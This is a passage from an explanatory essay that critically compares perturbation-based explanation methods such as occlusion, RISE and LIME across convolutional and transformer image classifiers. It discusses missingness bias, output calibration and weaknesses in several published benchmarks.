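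The language models that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used to write new words have a similar drawback. The models were given the opposite label so that they would turn a positive review into a negative one, or the reverse. This replaces a word's information with contrary information, and a network may respond differently to that than to simply losing the information. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the writing model may change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

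### Calibrating the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone and correct the outputs. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

bias = Σ p_masked(k) × ln(p_masked(k) / p_intact(k)), summed over all classes k

Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels only 10% "tumour" when parts of the scans are blacked out. The bias is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. The measure depends only on the totals, so if masking flipped every label, the bias would be zero because half the scans would still be labelled "tumour".

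Their method, MCal, takes the network's logits z for a masked input and computes corrected logits Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the intact input as often as possible. For example, if black patches always raised the logit for "healthy" by 2, MCal could subtract 2. Every local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one, so repeated runs should reach equally good solutions. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

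Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, a Llama model for text and XGBoost for tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture, although retraining did best on the brain scans. It also raised accuracy on masked inputs, so it did more than balance the class totals. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP were better with MCal at identifying regions that were enough to preserve the prediction. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in the outputs. But none of the vision tests used a convolutional network, so it is unclear whether such a simple correction would work as well on a ResNet whose predictions shift to "crossword puzzle" when images are masked.

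MCal interferes with the model less than retraining does. In the toy example, f outputs 0 for (0, 1), and a correction that receives only this 0 cannot recover x₂, so it can't make f depend on x₂ as retraining can. But MCal's target is still the prediction for the intact image, even when the mask covers the evidence for that prediction, so the correction may also hide some of the drop that a perturbation map is supposed to measure.

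The method is still mostly black-box because it doesn't need the network's weights, but it does need logits for many intact and masked inputs, and some commercial systems don't return logits. Each network, fill and masking rate needs its own correction. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, so fitting them to too few examples would lead to overfitting. The method also assumes that the model is a classifier. It could adjust a DQN's Q-values to restore the choice of action, but they would no longer be estimates of reward. A face-recognition system that returns only a similarity score provides no class logits to correct.

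## What can a comparison of explanation quality across architectures show?

Architectures react differently to masked images, so a perturbation method could well be more accurate on one architecture than on another. We can check this by running the same methods on several networks and comparing the scores. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) ran 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs that come with an exact outline of each object.

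The classifiers were ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, ViT-B/16, which is a standard vision transformer, and several newer designs. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of patches that attention compares, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention, and two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which requires less computation than standard attention.

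The main comparison used the pointing game. The boxes around the objects are large, so a random point scores 61%.

| Network | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Swin-B | 78% | 68% | 86% | 100% |
| PVT-v2 | 78% | 68% | 86% | 84% |
| MaxViT-S | 66% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| MobileViT-v2 | 92% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
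| EfficientViT-B1 | 96% | 92% | 80% | 70% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 88% | 78% | 90% | 55% |

All three perturbation methods scored lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, and occlusion on MaxViT-S was barely better than a random point. But occlusion did slightly better on the smaller EfficientViT than on ResNet-50, so this weakness doesn't apply to all transformers.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the explanation methods on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking on every network. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17.

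The perturbation methods ran on all eight networks, but so did the six gradient methods and both versions of Grad-CAM. Only the two methods that use attention weights were limited to ViT-B/16. Standard software can compute gradients for nearly any network that a user has downloaded, so needing only black-box access is an advantage mainly when the network is closed.

### Limits of the benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues write that they computed every score on all 1,000 photographs, but many scores seem to come from far fewer. For the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores end in an even digit. With 1,000 photographs, about half of the scores should be odd. With 50 photographs, each hit adds 2 percentage points, so every score would be even. If the sample was that small, occlusion's 66% on MaxViT-S has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is too large to distinguish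 it from the 61% for a random point.

A small sample would also lower the correlation between rankings. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the eleven methods scored between 88% and 92%, so their order is largely due to chance. To estimate this effect, one could rank the methods twice on the same network, using half the photographs each time, and correlate the two rankings. If that correlation were only 0.5, a correlation of 0.35 between different networks would be a small drop.

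The benchmark also converted every map to absolute values before scoring it, which can move the peak of an occlusion map because these maps contain negative values. Suppose covering a patch of background raises the score for "dog" by 0.3, and covering the dog's face lowers it by 0.2. The original map peaks on the face, but the absolute values peak on the background, so the benchmark counts a miss. RISE is not affected because its scores are never negative. Some of the differences between methods, and perhaps between networks, may come from this step.

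The paper gives the number of masks RISE used only as "thousands". A RISE map took 0.67 seconds on average. With 4,000 masks, the smaller number in the original RISE paper, a single graphics processor would have had to run about 6,000 images per second through these networks. That seems too fast for several of them, so RISE probably used fewer masks, which would make the maps noisier.

The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the team used a single random seed. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, so they draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures.

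One of the benchmark's tests, faithfulness correlation, is meant to measure fidelity directly. It alters 20 random sets of 224 pixels in each image and checks whether the sets with more claimed importance change the output more. The average scores all fell between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test could not separate the methods (p = 0.57). Individual images varied with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance alone would produce. For n unrelated pairs of numbers, the standard deviation of a correlation is about

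1 / √(n − 1) = 1 / √19 = 0.23

Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so altering it probably has little effect on the prediction. The result shows that this version of the test cannot establish whether the methods are equally faithful.

### Landing on the object

A faithful map can fail the pointing game. Wang and Wang (2022) showed this in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel contributes exactly its weight times its brightness. They changed the weight of the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the correct explanation peaked in the corner, and its pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%.

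The example is somewhat artificial because the corner pixel never affects which digit the network predicts. A map of the class probability would not highlight the pixel, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But a network may also use the background in ways that affect its answers, like the network that recognises cows by the grass.

If ViT-B/16 relies more than ResNet-50 on an object's surroundings, occlusion should hit the object less often on ViT-B/16, even if it is equally accurate on both networks. The drop from 95% to 76% could therefore reflect a real difference between the networks, more errors by occlusion on the transformer, or both.

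Scores also depend on how precisely the test defines the object. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of a map's importance that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure. Grad-CAM scored only 0.51 to 0.60 on the three networks where it had a perfect pointing-game score, and VarGrad, a gradient method, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. They did not compute these scores for the perturbation methods, which take much longer to run, so it is unclear how those methods' ranking would change.

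### Tests that remove pixels

Deletion and insertion tests avoid this problem because they measure the network's output rather than agreement with people. However, the Atari benchmark showed that they are biased towards maps made with the same fill that the test uses.

This can change how methods rank from one architecture to another. If black squares strongly affect a network's output, a black occlusion map may predict the test's results very well, because it already measures the same effect. A gradient map doesn't have this advantage, and occlusion's advantage is smaller on a network that black squares affect less. Occlusion would then appear to transfer badly, even if both maps described the networks' behaviour on intact images equally well.

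Wang and Wang found a more basic problem when they masked pixels of ImageNet photographs for the convolutional network VGG-16. Masking pixels in random order reduced accuracy faster than masking those that Grad-CAM ranked highest, so by this test a random map would be the better explanation. This is probably because random masking scatters holes across the picture, while masking by Grad-CAM's smooth map removes one region at a time and leaves the rest intact. A fairer comparison would use random maps as smooth as the map being tested.

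A more realistic fill may reduce the bias. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) tests explanations of vision transformers by replacing removed object parts with generated content. It reports higher and more consistent scores than with the usual approach across three ways of training a transformer, which suggests that some of the variation in ordinary tests comes from the fill. But consistent scores are not necessarily correct, since generated content may also restore some of the evidence that the test is supposed to remove.

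### A network built by hand

To find out how reliable these tests are, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built one by setting all its weights by hand. It receives an image with several coloured patches on a background of fixed colour, and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. For each colour (R, G, B), a detector examines every pixel (r, g, b) and computes

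C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each I is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise, so C is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the detections. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter.

Training a network on artificial images does not give the same certainty about which features it uses. Zhang and colleagues trained one on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects, so a map that marked both would have been wrong.

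They then gave their hand-built network extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the count at random, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. They ranked explanation methods by how well their maps matched the known answer, and compared this ranking with those from the insertion and deletion tests. Without the extra channels, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. With the channels, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. The tests can therefore rank explanation methods differently for two networks that use exactly the same pixels, because one of the networks reacts to unfamiliar colours.

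Zhang and colleagues also define model-agnostic faithfulness precisely. For a class of networks F, a fidelity measure M and a threshold γ, a method has it if

M(explanation of f) ≥ γ for every network f in F

This claim is weaker than equal fidelity on every network, because fidelity may vary as long as it stays above γ. It is still very hard to prove, since F may contain infinitely many networks, but a single failure would refute it.

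The study set γ at 0.5 and used the F1 score, which is high only if a map marks most of the relevant pixels and little else. Occlusion passed when its squares had the background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when they were black, (0, 0, 0), although a person could barely tell the two colours apart. LIME passed with superpixels from SAM, a neural network for segmenting images, and failed with superpixels from Felzenszwalb, an older algorithm. Occlusion and LIME are therefore not faithful with every setting, but these results don't show how often they fail on trained networks. The study did not include transformers.

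### Accuracy limits the scores

Suppose a face-recognition study runs deletion and insertion tests on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a network correctly classifies 60% of intact pairs, its accuracy will usually fall from 60% to 50% as pixels are removed, so it can hardly score above 60 for any map. This limit makes the network look well explained on the deletion test, where lower scores are better, and badly explained on the insertion test, where higher scores are better.

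The following made-up example shows how this can mislead.

| | Accuracy on intact pairs | Deletion, random map | Deletion, map being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| Network B | 99 | 85 | 65 |

Network A has a better deletion score than network B (55 against 65, where lower is better), but its map is only 1 point better than a random map, while network B's is 20 points better. Comparing each map with a random one avoids the error of ranking network A's map higher based on the raw scores. It doesn't make the networks fully comparable, because even a perfect map could be only a few points better than a random one on network A.

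It is better to compare networks of equal accuracy, or to use only images that both networks judge correctly. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, scored explanations only for correct predictions from networks with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.80, which excludes networks that are close to guessing. But each network then has its own set of test images, and a weaker network's set probably contains fewer difficult ones. Using only the images that every network classified correctly would avoid this.

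### Size, training and settings

Some comparisons change the explanation method along with the network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses Grad-CAM for convolutional networks and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, for a small transformer. The transformer regained more than 60% confidence when 40% of the pixels were restored, whereas the convolutional networks needed nearly all of them. The difference could come from the explanation methods, how the networks use the image, or how they react to incomplete images. A perturbation method can run on both kinds of network, so using one would have ruled out the first possibility.

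Even so, the same settings can affect networks differently. Kowsar and colleagues ran occlusion with a square of 10 by 10 pixels on ResNet-50 and on two transformers that divide the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. On the transformers, the square covers at most a tenth of a patch, so most of the patch stays visible. ResNet-50 has no such patches. Enlarging the square to match the patches would change the comparison in another way, because the square would cover about ten times as much of the image.

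The two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP, have the same design, but ViT-Base learned to classify images while CLIP learned to match images with captions. In the overall ranking of eleven methods, occlusion came third on ResNet-50, fifth on ViT-Base and first on CLIP. Its rank therefore changed more with the training (four places) than with the switch from the convolutional ResNet-50 to ViT-Base (two places).

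The ranking exaggerates these differences. Occlusion's average rank was 5.0 on ResNet-50, 5.3 on ViT-Base and 4.3 on CLIP across the study's six kinds of images, which included natural photographs and medical scans. SmoothGrad's position changed more clearly, from first on ResNet-50 to eleventh on ViT-Base.

One result in the study looks like a measurement error. Occlusion maps on ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of exactly zero, meaning they did not change when the researchers added noise to the image, while those on ViT-Base had a sensitivity of 0.467. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to the occluding square's fixed path, but the square followed a fixed path on both networks. Noise normally changes a network's output at least slightly, so the map should change slightly too.

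Researchers need matched training and several networks of similar size for each design to attribute a difference to architecture. The number of networks matters more than the number of images. With three networks per design, a perfect separation in a given direction would occur by chance 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six networks into two labelled groups of three. With five per design, it would occur 1 time in 252.

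### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, removed several of these confounds at once. They created 50 species of cartoon birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the images come from 3D models, they can remove the beak and draw the scene again, which leaves no hole to fill. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so the network has already been trained on birds with missing parts.

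The researchers measure how much each part matters by removing it and recording the drop in the network's score for the correct species. They then add up the importance that the map gives to each part, and compute the rank correlation ρ between the two lists. The final score is

½ + ½ × average ρ

so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, suppose the true order of importance is beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and a map swaps the first two. Then ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

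VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 identified 98% to 100% of the complete birds correctly, so accuracy can hardly explain differences between them. Removing background objects almost never affected their answers, which means a good map of these networks should highlight the bird.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
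| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

RISE ranked the parts better than any other method on the transformer (0.79) but only slightly better than chance on ResNet-50 (0.56). Hesse and colleagues checked how much such scores vary by retraining the networks and scoring two gradient methods again, and the scores changed by at most 0.031. They didn't repeat this for RISE, but the gap between its two scores is large enough that it is probably real.

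This is better evidence against equal fidelity than the pointing-game scores, though it doesn't show why RISE did badly on ResNet-50. The other two methods also scored lowest on ResNet-50. Perhaps the five parts affect ResNet-50's output about equally, so that tiny differences determine their true order. Alternatively, RISE's dimmed images, which were not in the training data, may disrupt ResNet-50's predictions more than the transformer's. But VGG16 is also a convolutional network, and Jain and colleagues found much the same missingness bias in it as in ResNet-50, so this alone is unlikely to explain the result.

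Averages over several tests need care, as LIME's scores illustrate. Hesse and colleagues used LIME only to mark pixels as important or unimportant, not to rank them. In their table, it therefore scores zero on the test of importance order, and it also scores zero on a test that compares explanations of different species. These zeros lower its overall average to about 0.3 on every network, although it scored between 0.86 and 0.91 at finding the relevant parts.

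Like plain occlusion, the test also underestimates the importance of redundant parts. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, the measured importance of both will be low. Removing pairs of parts would reveal this and would require only ten more images per bird.

### Baselines and interventions

A random map shows how quickly each network fails when pixels are removed in random order. It would have helped interpret the CorrRISE results, in which deletion scores got worse and insertion scores better as face-recognition networks got deeper. But a random map is easy to beat. In one test in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025), maps made for one network beat random maps on every measure when scored on another, presumably because both networks use similar parts of the image.

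A map made for a different network is therefore a useful second baseline. If a map of network A predicts A's behaviour no better than a map of network B does, the map of A may show where the useful information in the image is, but not what is specific to A. Jain and colleagues included both baselines when they tested LIME.

Researchers can also make maps with several fills and test each map with the fills not used to make it. Black, blur and noise give nine combinations of map and test, six of which use different fills. If a method does better on one architecture in all six, its advantage is less likely to come from a matching fill. The result would be even stronger if one fill were realistic generated content.

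Behavioural interventions, such as recolouring the bricks in Breakout, avoid masks. Researchers can test explanations this way by using the maps to make opposite predictions about two networks. Suppose the maps indicate that face-recognition network A relies mainly on the eyes and network B mainly on the mouth. Researchers could then photograph people wearing sunglasses or a scarf over the mouth. If A loses 20 points of accuracy with sunglasses and 2 with scarves, while B loses 3 with sunglasses and 15 with scarves, the maps were right about the difference.

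Using two interventions is important because, if the researchers tested only sunglasses, A might do worse simply from coping badly with any change. Even with both, the approach can test only features that someone has thought of changing.

### A game agent and an emotion network

Few studies have run the same perturbation methods on both a game agent and a face network. One is *Implementation and Comparison of Occlusion-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2020), a University of Augsburg bachelor's thesis by Benedikt Limmer, who later co-authored the Atari benchmark. Limmer ran occlusion, RISE, Noise Sensitivity and LIME on a DQN agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man and on a network that recognises eight facial expressions of emotion. The second network does not identify people.

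RISE and LIME, which used black to hide parts of the image, worked on both networks without changes. Occlusion with grey squares and Noise Sensitivity with its usual blur gave reasonable maps for the faces but highlighted seemingly random parts of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent receives the game in greyscale, where the walls are grey, and Limmer suspected that it processed the grey patches as walls. Switching both methods to black produced maps that highlighted Pac-Man and nearby ghosts. The switch also removed the main difference between the two methods, since Noise Sensitivity no longer blurred anything.

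Limmer concludes that the methods are model-agnostic but not "domain agnostic", because the right fill depends on the type of input. The thesis gives a clear example of a setting that had to change between two networks, which is enough to refute the claim that the same settings work everywhere.

The comparison provides no evidence about architecture, because both networks are convolutional and they differ in task, training, image size and colour. Limmer chose black squares because the maps then looked right, but an agent might really react strongly to grey patches in the maze. In the later Atari benchmark, grey squares on Pac-Man predicted the agent's reaction to noise far better than black squares did.

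The thesis also never applied the same quality test to both networks. It ran the parameter-randomisation test only on the agent and the insertion test only on the emotion network, using four faces. RISE did best overall, but four game states and four faces are too few to establish a ranking.

### Claims that each design supports

| Design | Strongest claim that a clear result supports |
|---|---|
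| Run a method on several architectures | The method can run on those architectures. |
| Pointing game | The map's highest point falls on labelled objects more often for one network than for another. |
| Pixel removal on one network with one fill | One method predicts that network's reaction to that fill better than another method does. |
| The same removal test on two networks, without baselines | The scores differ, but the cause may be the maps, the fill or the networks' accuracy. |
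| Removal tests with several fills, equal accuracy and random maps | The method predicts one network's reactions to missing content better than the other's. |
| The same tests plus maps from other networks | The method captures something specific to the network it explains. |
| Hand-built network with known causes | A method that fails is not faithful on every network with those settings. A pass shows only that it works on this network. |
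| Trained networks and images with removable parts | The method ranks the parts more accurately on one of these networks than on another. |
| Several networks per architecture, with the same size and training | A difference in any of these scores comes from the architecture. |
| Behavioural intervention | Two networks respond differently to a change in a particular feature. |
| Two networks and a handful of images | A setting that works in one case can fail in another. |
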